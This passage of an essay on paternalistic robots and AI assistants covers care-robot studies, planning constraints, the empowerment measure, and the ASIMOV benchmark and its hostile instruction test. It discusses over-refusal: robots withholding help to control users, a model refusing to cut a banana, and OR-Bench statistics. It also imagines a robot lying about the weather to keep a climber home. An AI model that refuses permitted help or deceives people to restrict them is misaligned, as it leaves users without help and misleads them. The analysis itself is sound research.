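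One participant proposed opening the fishing forum on Frank's robot and pretending it was an accident. Frank could have closed it at once, so he would have lost no options, but he would have been right to feel tricked. It is hard to respect a person's judgment while using a nudge that works only if he doesn't know about it.

The participants' views differed most from Sorell's over falls. Louis had once lain on the floor for several hours and developed a bladder infection. In every group, the predominant view was that the robot should summon help after a fall even if the user objected. Most supported a compromise in which the robot first gave the user time to get up. A Dutch paid carer suggested an alarm if he stayed in the same place for ten minutes. Louis could adjust the delay within narrow limits and choose whom the robot called, but he couldn't turn the alarm off. Draper and Sorell concluded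 that safety might matter more than they had supposed.

The ten-minute delay before the alarm addresses most of Louis's objection. He doesn't want his relatives rushing round every time he falls, because he can usually get up by himself. That is a good reason to wait, but it doesn't apply when he can't get up. If he understood this and still wanted no alarm, overriding him would be hard paternalism. The burden on his daughters-in-law, who had to stay with him while he recovered, would be a separate reason to override him.

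The study was qualitative, so it can't show how common these opinions are. Its participants were reacting to written stories. The researchers designed these to bring out conflicts between the six values, and acknowledge that doing so almost certainly biased the results. People who had lived with such a robot for a year might feel differently about its alarms.

Sorell's argument covers only competent adults. The "dignity of risk", which the American writer Robert Perske introduced in a 1972 paper on people with intellectual disabilities, also applies to people who aren't competent to make every decision. Perske argued that ordinary life involves risk, and that protecting people from all of it denies them their dignity and the chance to develop. His argument supports letting Ruth, who has Alzheimer's disease, walk to the park with some chance of a fall, even on a day when she can't explain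 her route. But it doesn't settle how much risk is acceptable for someone who can't judge it, so her robot would still have a reason to keep her away from a busy road.

### Refusing help to someone who depends on the machine

When the robot won't carry Joe's surfboard, he picks it up himself. Marie and Nina have fewer alternatives, and it is harder to say whether a robot that refuses to help them restricts their freedom.

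One view is that a robot doesn't restrict its user's freedom by refusing to help. Freedom to do something doesn't include a right to other people's help with it, and a human carer may decline to fetch a patient's cigarettes without restricting her. If the robot does nothing, its user can still do whatever she could do before it arrived. Refusal can even help her stay independent, since people who have a robot fetch things for them may lose the ability to do it themselves, as a few participants noted. In Marie's case, her nurse also wants her to walk to the kitchen and let the robot carry the drinks back, because moving around helps her ulcers heal. Sorell and Draper say that a robot which refuses to do what a person could reasonably do for herself isn't necessarily working against her autonomy.

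The opposing view is that this comparison is wrong, because once a robot is in the house, relatives may visit less and the user may give up other arrangements. A refusal can then leave her worse off than if the robot had never come. Several participants worried that Marie would become dehydrated if the robot refused to bring her water, and one found it "dreadful" that Nina's robot could withhold help. A human carer may refuse out of tiredness or conscience, but a robot has no such reasons of its own, so its refusal is only a way for somebody else to control the user.

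Both views are right about some cases, depending mostly on how easily the person can get the same thing in another way. An unbelted driver could satisfy the interlock in a few seconds by fastening his belt. Marie is afraid of falling and finds walking painful, so the same kind of conditional refusal is much harsher for her.

It also matters what the robot refuses to do. If it won't carry Anna's rope to a cliff, it is only declining to take part in the climb, but if it won't bring in her groceries until she gives up climbing, it is using her dependence on it to control the rest of her life. Nina's robot does something similar when it withholds unrelated help until she is polite. Machines shouldn't have this kind of power over competent adults, even to keep them safe.

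Draper and Sorell and many of their participants thought an agreement made before the robot arrives could settle some of these disputes. The provider would explain what the robot can do, ask the user which functions she wants, and perhaps offer a trial period. If she agrees that it should make her walk to the kitchen, she has less reason to complain when it does. But one participant recognized that this assumes she had a real choice. If the alternative was a care home, she may have agreed to terms she strongly disliked. Whatever she signed, the robot should therefore never try to change her behavior by withholding water, food, medicine or a call for help.

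## Rules written for robots and AI assistants

A seat-belt interlock deals with one danger its designers anticipated. A general-purpose robot will meet dangers nobody has listed, so it needs a broader rule. The First Law is broad, but read literally it leads to a ban on rugby. Since 1994, researchers and companies have written several alternatives, some as logical constraints, one as a formula and others in plain English.

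### Constraints on a plan

*The First Law of Robotics* (Weld and Etzioni, 1994) discusses programs that receive a goal and search for a sequence of actions to achieve it. In one scenario, a user tells such a program to bring disk use below 90 per cent, and it does so by deleting irreplaceable documents that nobody has backed up. In another, a construction robot told to fill a pothole does so but leaves a steamroller, lumps of tar and an oil slick on a busy highway.

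One remedy would be to give the agent a score for every possible state of the world, much like the expected-loss rule for Anna's rugby match. Weld and Etzioni decided against this because the agent would have to look for the best plan instead of an acceptable one, and in the worst case it would have to examine every plan. They used two kinds of constraint instead:

| Constraint | What it requires | If it conflicts with an order |
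| --- | --- | --- |
| dont-disturb(C) | If C is true at the start, no action may make it false at any point | The constraint wins |
| restore(C) | If C is true at the start, it must be true again at the end | The order wins |

To see how the first kind works, take their rule for protecting documents:

dont-disturb(written.to.tape(f) ∨ isa(f, file))

The symbol ∨ means "or", and *f* stands for any file. The rule requires that every file either has a copy on tape or still exists on the disk. Suppose the agent wants to free some space by deleting a document called paper.tex, which has no copy on tape. The deletion would break the rule, so the agent has four possible responses:

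1. **Disavow.** If the file was already missing at the start, there is no new violation. But paper.tex exists, so this response is unavailable.
2. **Confront.** If the action does damage only under certain conditions, the agent can make sure that those conditions don't hold. Deleting a file always removes it, so this fails too.
3. **Evade.** The agent can make the other half of the rule true by copying the paper to tape.
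4. **Refuse.** The agent can drop the deletion and look for another way to free space.

The agent will therefore back up the paper before deleting it, or delete something else. If it can do neither, it must disobey the order.

A restore constraint is weaker. An agent searching through compressed mail files may uncompress them as long as it compresses them again afterwards. If it can only carry out the user's order by leaving a file uncompressed, it still carries out the order.

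If a designer writes a dont-disturb constraint for unbroken bones, the robot may not break Anna's collarbone even if she orders it to, so it can't join in the tackling. But it can watch other people tackle her, because the constraint covers only its own actions. A robot that does nothing satisfies every dont-disturb constraint. Weld and Etzioni point out that the agent must avoid creating new violations but needn't correct existing ones, such as a private file that strangers can already read. Their basic method therefore resembles the shortened First Law at Hyper Base. It wouldn't forbid sport, but it also wouldn't make a robot save the toddler in the pond.

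They suggest covering people who harm themselves by adding a term that specifies whose actions the constraint applies to. If the term is "self", the constraint applies only to the agent's own actions, as before. If it is "Sam", the agent also tries to stop Sam from breaking the rule, and if it is "everyone", the agent tries to stop everybody. A constraint against breaking bones that applied to everyone would bring back the ban on rugby.

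Weld and Etzioni allow other classes of people, so a designer could choose a narrower group. If the constraint applied only to small children, the robot would keep a toddler away from the pond and let Anna play. But group membership is a poor substitute for voluntary choice, because Anna is an adult whether she is sober or too drunk to climb.

Weld and Etzioni see further problems with the extension. The agent has no representation of other people's goals, so tidying up after them may defeat those goals. It also can't easily tell when someone has finished, so a robot that must return the ball to its cupboard might do so at half-time. If the agent has incomplete information about the world, it may turn down useful work and spend all its time checking for dangers it might be able to prevent.

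Sport raises another difficulty because the method assumes that the agent knows everything relevant about the starting situation, that nothing else changes the world, and that each action has a fixed, predictable result. A tackle doesn't have a fixed result. If the designer lists a broken bone among its effects, the robot will treat every tackle as causing a fracture, and if the designer leaves it out, the robot will treat every tackle as safe. The method can't represent a one-in-a-hundred chance of a fracture, so it can't express a sensible answer to premise 2.

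A restore constraint on everyone's bones would suit rugby better. The robot would let the match go ahead if Anna ordered it to, and would get her fracture treated afterwards. But some changes can't be reversed, as Weld and Etzioni acknowledge, and a broken neck is one of them.

Weld and Etzioni's most promising idea for sport concerns resources that an agent has to use up. An agent making an omelet must break some eggs, but it shouldn't break more than it needs. They propose a constraint called "min-consume", which would have the agent use as little as possible while still achieving its goal. If the goal is to hold a rugby match and the agent must spare the players' bodies, it would still hold the match but look for the safest way to do so, perhaps with better padding or on softer ground. Weld and Etzioni left this constraint for later work, because finding the plan that uses the least may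 again mean examining every plan.

### Keeping people's options open

Constraints of this kind require someone to define harm. Salge and Polani (2017), in *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, doubt that a robot could understand the word, since people dispute its meaning in court. They propose that the robot calculate how much influence a person has over what happens to her and try to keep that influence high.

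The measure is called empowerment. It is the largest amount of information that a person's actions can carry about what she will perceive later. For a single step, the formula is:

E(r) = max over p(a) of I(S′; A | r)

Here *r* is the present situation, *A* is the person's action, and *S′* is what she perceives afterwards. The probabilities *p(a)* describe how she might choose between actions. *I* is the mutual information between action and result, measured in bits:

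I(S′; A | r) = Σ p(a) p(s′ | a, r) log₂ [p(s′ | a, r) / p(s′ | r)]

The sum covers every combination of an action *a* and a result *s′*. The formula uses whichever *p(a)* makes the total largest, so it measures what the person could do, regardless of what she intends. Empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of results if each action reliably leads to a different one, and zero if every action leads to the same one.

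Suppose Anna can walk from a mountain hut to any of eight places, one of them a cliff. Her empowerment is log₂ 8 = 3 bits. If a robot locks the door and leaves her a choice of two rooms, her empowerment falls to log₂ 2 = 1 bit. A robot that maximizes her empowerment therefore has a reason not to lock her in, even without a rule about imprisonment. The First Law gives it no such reason unless captivity counts as harm. Williamson's humanoids would also have done badly by this measure, because they left Underhill with nothing to do.

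Salge and Polani illustrate the idea with a simulation in which a laser blocks a person's path but can't damage the robot. Her empowerment is highest when the robot stands in the beam so that she can pass. The robot has a reason to do this only when she is close enough to the laser to get through. It also has a reason not to stand beside her, where it would get in her way.

Salge and Polani describe a computer game in which the player's companion is controlled by a combination of the player's empowerment, its own empowerment, and the influence of one on the other. When enemies threaten both, the companion first saves itself, then rescues the player, who takes only minor damage in the meantime. This breaks the ranking of the Three Laws. They reply that the player might rationally accept a small injury to keep a companion who can help later.

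### Empowerment and a deadly sport

A dead person can't affect anything, so her empowerment is zero. The robot would therefore pull the toddler out of the pond without needing a separate instruction to prevent death. But because death reduces empowerment to zero, the risk of a fatal fall may also count against climbing.

In the simplest version of the method, a robot calculates the average empowerment of the situations that could follow each of its possible actions, and chooses the action with the highest average. Suppose Anna plans to spend today on the cliff, with a probability *q* of a fatal fall, and the robot compares the empowerment she would have this evening under each of its possible actions.

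| What the robot does | Where Anna can go this evening | Average empowerment in bits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lets her climb | Eight places if she survives | 3(1 − q) |
| Closes the cliff permanently | Seven places | 2.81 |
| Locks her in the hut permanently | Two rooms | 1 |
| Closes the cliff until this evening | Eight places | 3 |

Locking the climber in is better than letting her climb only if the climb is more than 67 per cent likely to kill her. Closing the cliff permanently is better only if that risk is above about 6.4 per cent. At the earlier figure of 10 micromorts a day, or 0.001 per cent, the robot would do neither.

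But closing the cliff for the day is better at any risk above zero, because 3 is more than 3(1 − q). The robot would therefore close it every morning and reopen it every evening. Anna would never climb, even though she would have eight places to choose from when she went to bed each night.

A designer could partly fix this by also counting Anna's options during the day. If the robot averages the morning and the evening, closing the cliff for the day scores 2.90 and letting her climb scores 3 − 1.5q, so closing it again scores higher only when q is above 6.4 per cent. But the robot might instead keep her at home by lying about the weather. This measure of empowerment gives it no reason to be honest, because a false forecast takes away none of the places she could walk to and so scores the full 3 bits.

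Both problems arise because the measure counts Anna's options but not what she gains by using them, so the formula leaves out her rating of 80 for a year of climbing. Salge and Polani observe that an agent maximizing its own empowerment might like to be where it could jump off a cliff, but wouldn't jump if the fall would break it. That is sensible for a robot looking after itself. But a robot applying the same measure to Anna would want her to be free to climb and still prefer that she didn't.

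Rugby does badly for another reason. Suppose Anna has the ball and can run to any of four positions. If nobody is in her way, her empowerment is 2 bits. If her opponents let her reach her chosen position only half the time, and she otherwise ends up in one of the four at random, her empowerment falls to about 0.45 bits. If they make her choice irrelevant to where she ends up, it is zero.

A robot maximizing this quantity would have a reason to clear Anna's opponents off the pitch, even if none of them could injure her. Salge and Polani report that an agent driven by its own empowerment tends to avoid unpredictable agents and situations, but a player wants opponents who are hard to predict. A longer time horizon might help, since Anna can choose what to do after the match, but the robot would still count the eighty minutes of play as a loss.

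The length of the horizon is the main number a designer has to set. A horizon of a few seconds is enough to stop a bullet or a fall into a pit, but it would miss brain damage that develops over a boxer's career. Salge and Polani accept that a robot would need a much longer horizon to account for such effects, and the amount of calculation grows dramatically as the horizon gets longer.

The designer also has to decide which of Anna's perceptions to include in the model. If it records only her position, only her mobility counts. A head injury that affected her memory but not her legs would make no difference, and the summit would be just another place to stand. Including what she can see might give the view some value.

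Empowerment works better as a warning sign than as a goal, and Salge and Polani don't present it as a complete account of ethical behavior. A sudden fall in someone's empowerment, whether from a current at sea or a locked door, is a good reason for a robot to check what is happening, but not a good one for calling off a match.

### The ASIMOV benchmark

In 2009, roboticists dismissed the idea of building Asimov's Laws into robots because the Laws are written in English and nobody could turn them into code. Language models have largely removed this obstacle. A designer can now put a list of rules, often called a constitution, at the start of the instructions to the model that controls the robot. Sermanet and colleagues at Google DeepMind released the ASIMOV benchmark in 2025 partly to find out which rules work best.

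The benchmark has three kinds of questions. Some use photographs of homes and offices to which an image generator has added something dangerous, such as a chainsaw on a table. Others present moral dilemmas, many from science fiction. The rest come from the American hospital injury reports that also supply the national figures for sports injuries.

To produce the injury questions, the researchers gave Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro model 338,265 case reports from 2023. For each report, the model described the situation just before the accident, usually from the injured person's point of view, and suggested actions that would make an injury more or less likely. In one example, a 68-year-old woman fetches a chair to reach something on the top shelf of her closet, and the suggested action is to stand on the very edge of the chair. In another, a school custodian who has just mopped a hallway can either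 put out warning signs or leave without them. Because some injuries are much more common than others, the researchers adjusted the mix to cover a wider range.

People then labeled 1,140 of the instructions in the test set, including 163 from the injury questions, as undesirable or not. The researchers asked each model whether an instruction was undesirable or, if the model had a constitution, whether the instruction violated it. They counted a reported violation as a judgment that the instruction was undesirable. The score is the percentage of answers that match the human labels.

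They also ran a hostile version of the test, which told the model to swap its ideas of good and bad but still follow its constitution strictly. This shows how much guidance comes from the rules themselves. The table gives some results for Gemini 1.5 Pro on the whole benchmark:

| Rules | Normal | Hostile | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 83.6% | 33.6% | 58.6% |
| Asimov's Three Laws | 85.1% | 65.1% | 75.1% |
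| Three Laws, amended twice | 83.0% | 60.9% | 71.9% |
| Three Laws, amended ten times | 81.5% | 54.0% | 67.7% |
| 128 generated rules, amended ten times | 87.7% | 80.9% | 84.3% |

In normal use, the Three Laws scored only 1.5 points higher than no rules, and the best generated rules only 4.1 points higher. Even the three-word constitution "Do no harm" scored 86.3 per cent. Most of the score in normal use therefore seems to reflect the model's own judgment. The rules mattered much more in the hostile test, though the model without rules was at a disadvantage because it had to answer a vaguer question.

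On the injury questions alone, Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 87.6 per cent with the Three Laws and 89.7 per cent without rules. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo scored 92.0 per cent with the Three Laws and 90.6 per cent without rules. Neither difference means much, because two percentage points is only three or four of the 163 labeled instructions. Both models scored highest with a set of six generated rules, at 94.7 per cent for Gemini and 93.2 per cent for GPT-4 Turbo.

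### How the rules were generated and amended

For each dangerous scene in the edited photographs, a model wrote a rule that would prevent the danger, such as never pointing a running chainsaw at a living being. The researchers then combined thousands of these rules into shorter lists, leaving out rules that repeated or contradicted others.

To amend a rule, a model generates a situation in which the rule gives a bad result, then adds an exception or qualification to deal with it. It can repeat the process with the amended rule. For the First Law, the model described a robot that could save a patient by operating but was not allowed to injure a human being. The amendment let the robot injure someone to minimize harm.

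This change brings the Law closer to how Asimov's own robots usually behave, but every amended version of the Three Laws in the researchers' main results scored lower on average than the original. "Minimize harm" may leave more to the model's interpretation, which would make the rule easier to distort with a hostile instruction. Amendments did help in a separate test with seven dangerous commands to a self-driving car. Sermanet and colleagues found that a four-law version of Asimov's rules caught five of the commands at first and all seven after five rounds of amendment.

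More detailed rules resist distortion better. A model can apply the rule "stay inside the fence" without knowing what is good. But the best constitution in the table is about 298,000 characters long, which makes it slow to use and very hard for people to check. A list of 32 rules, about 12,500 characters long, averaged 82.3 per cent, only two points lower.

The generated rules don't make clear whether a robot should let someone play a dangerous sport. In one list, drawn from science fiction, the first rule puts human safety above all other goals, and the fourth requires the robot to seek and respect people's explicit choices. If Anna chooses to play rugby, the first rule seems to forbid the match and the fourth to allow it. Another list, generated from photographs, requires the robot to prioritize human safety, to share safety information when appropriate, and to obtain consent before performing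 any action. A robot following that list could apparently warn Anna about the danger, but it would need her consent to stop her from playing.

### Why agreement on what is undesirable isn't enough

Suppose the benchmark included the instruction "Play the second half with a sore ankle". Most people would probably label it undesirable, and a model that agreed would get a point. But the label doesn't specify what a robot should do. Mentioning the ankle, refusing to fetch the player's boots, calling the coach and holding the player in the dressing room are all compatible with it.

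People can also mean different things by the same answer. One person might think a player is foolish to play on but free to decide, while another might think somebody should stop her. The benchmark allows only two answers, so it treats these opinions as the same. A model could therefore match every label and still be unable to tell when to intervene.

The proposed rules are meant only to keep the robot from doing dangerous things itself. A separate "safety brain" would check the instructions sent to the robot's body and block any that broke the constitution. Such a check can't make the robot stop Anna's match. But if a designer used the same judgments to trigger interventions, they would be relying on labels that nobody gave for that purpose.

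The overall score also doesn't show whether a model is too cautious. Suppose people label 100 instructions undesirable and another 100 acceptable. One model's only mistakes are missing 20 of the undesirable instructions, and a second model's only mistakes are flagging 20 of the acceptable ones. Both score 90 per cent, but only the second would bother people with warnings about harmless activities. The designer of a protective machine needs to know the two error rates separately.

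Sermanet and colleagues saw some excessive caution when they connected a model to a live video call. It refused to approve cutting a banana with a knife, on the grounds that the banana was fragile. It also objected to cutting an egg because an egg was a living thing. They regard the egg objection as a moral judgment that some people share. One of the generated rules told the robot to avoid touching door handles without adult supervision, which they note could be sensible in some healthcare settings. They conclude that people should edit each constitution for the place where the robot will work.

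They suggest that people could vote on the labels, and that the voters should represent the people the robot will serve. The choice of voters matters a great deal in sport, because the general public might label many rugby tackles undesirable, while the club's members would label few that way. But even the club's members shouldn't vote on whether Anna may take a risk to herself.

The scores come from models that their developers have since replaced. In September 2025, some of the same researchers released a successor to the benchmark in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues). It includes generated videos in which a safe situation becomes dangerous, and tests whether a model recognizes the need to intervene. This is closer to the problem a robot faces at a cliff, but a model that always detected when a situation became dangerous would still have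 to determine whether the climber had chosen to take the risk.

### Written rules for AI assistants

Unlike a robot that can lock a gate, a chat assistant can be paternalistic only in milder ways, by refusing to help, withholding information or burying its answer in warnings. AI companies publish rules for how their assistants should behave.

Sermanet and colleagues tested an early set of nine short principles from Anthropic, which scored 86.4 per cent in normal use on the whole benchmark. The constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 is much longer and directly addresses dangerous activities. If someone wants help with a legal activity that would endanger only themselves, Claude should weigh their welfare against their autonomy and generally favor autonomy.

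Suppose Anna asks for help planning an unroped climb. Under this guidance, Claude may say it is worried, but it should normally help her. The word "generally" allows exceptions, so the position is closer to Arneson's than to Feinberg's. Signs that she was drunk or fourteen would be good reasons for an exception. Rugby is less straightforward because players also endanger each other. But the constitution lists consent among the factors Claude should consider when judging harm, and Anna's opponents have agreed to play.

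The constitution also treats causing harm differently from failing to prevent it. Anthropic wants Claude to take special responsibility for harm it causes, and places many limits on stepping in to prevent harm that nobody has asked it to address. The constitution therefore rejects the full inaction clause but keeps a small part of it, since Claude should always refer people to emergency services or give basic safety information when someone's life is at risk.

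OpenAI's rules, called the Model Spec, lead to a similar result. The 2025 editions are meant to give users as much autonomy as is safe and feasible. If someone may be in imminent danger, the assistant should offer safety information and encourage the person to get help, but it shouldn't try to intervene beyond its role in the conversation. An assistant following these rules would tell Joe about the current and leave the decision to him. In December 2025, OpenAI added principles for users aged 13 to 17 that put their safety ahead of other goals. An assistant may therefore be more cautious with a teenager who asks about the same swim, much as Mill made an exception for children.

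Neither document would forbid sport. But both were written for assistants that mostly talk, and it is easier to respect a person's choice when the only alternative is to lecture them. A company that put the same model in a robot with arms would have to decide whether the limits on intervention still applied when the robot could catch a falling person.

Written rules also don't guarantee the behavior they describe. Anthropic's constitution warns against adding needless caveats, moralizing when nobody asked, and refusing reasonable requests because of unlikely harms, which suggests these are common faults. *OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2025) measured needless refusals with about 80,000 prompts that sound harmful but are safe to answer. Models that refused more of the truly harmful requests also tended to refuse more of the safe ones. A developer who measured only refusals of harmful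 requests could therefore make a model seem safer by making it refuse more of everything.

A test that only counts refusals would miss much of the paternalism Anna might meet. An assistant could pass by answering her question about the climb while advising her six times to stay at home. To detect this, a test would have to include legal activities that are dangerous mainly to the person asking, and check whether the assistant gives her the facts she needs, how often it repeats a warning, and whether it still helps after she says she understands the risk.
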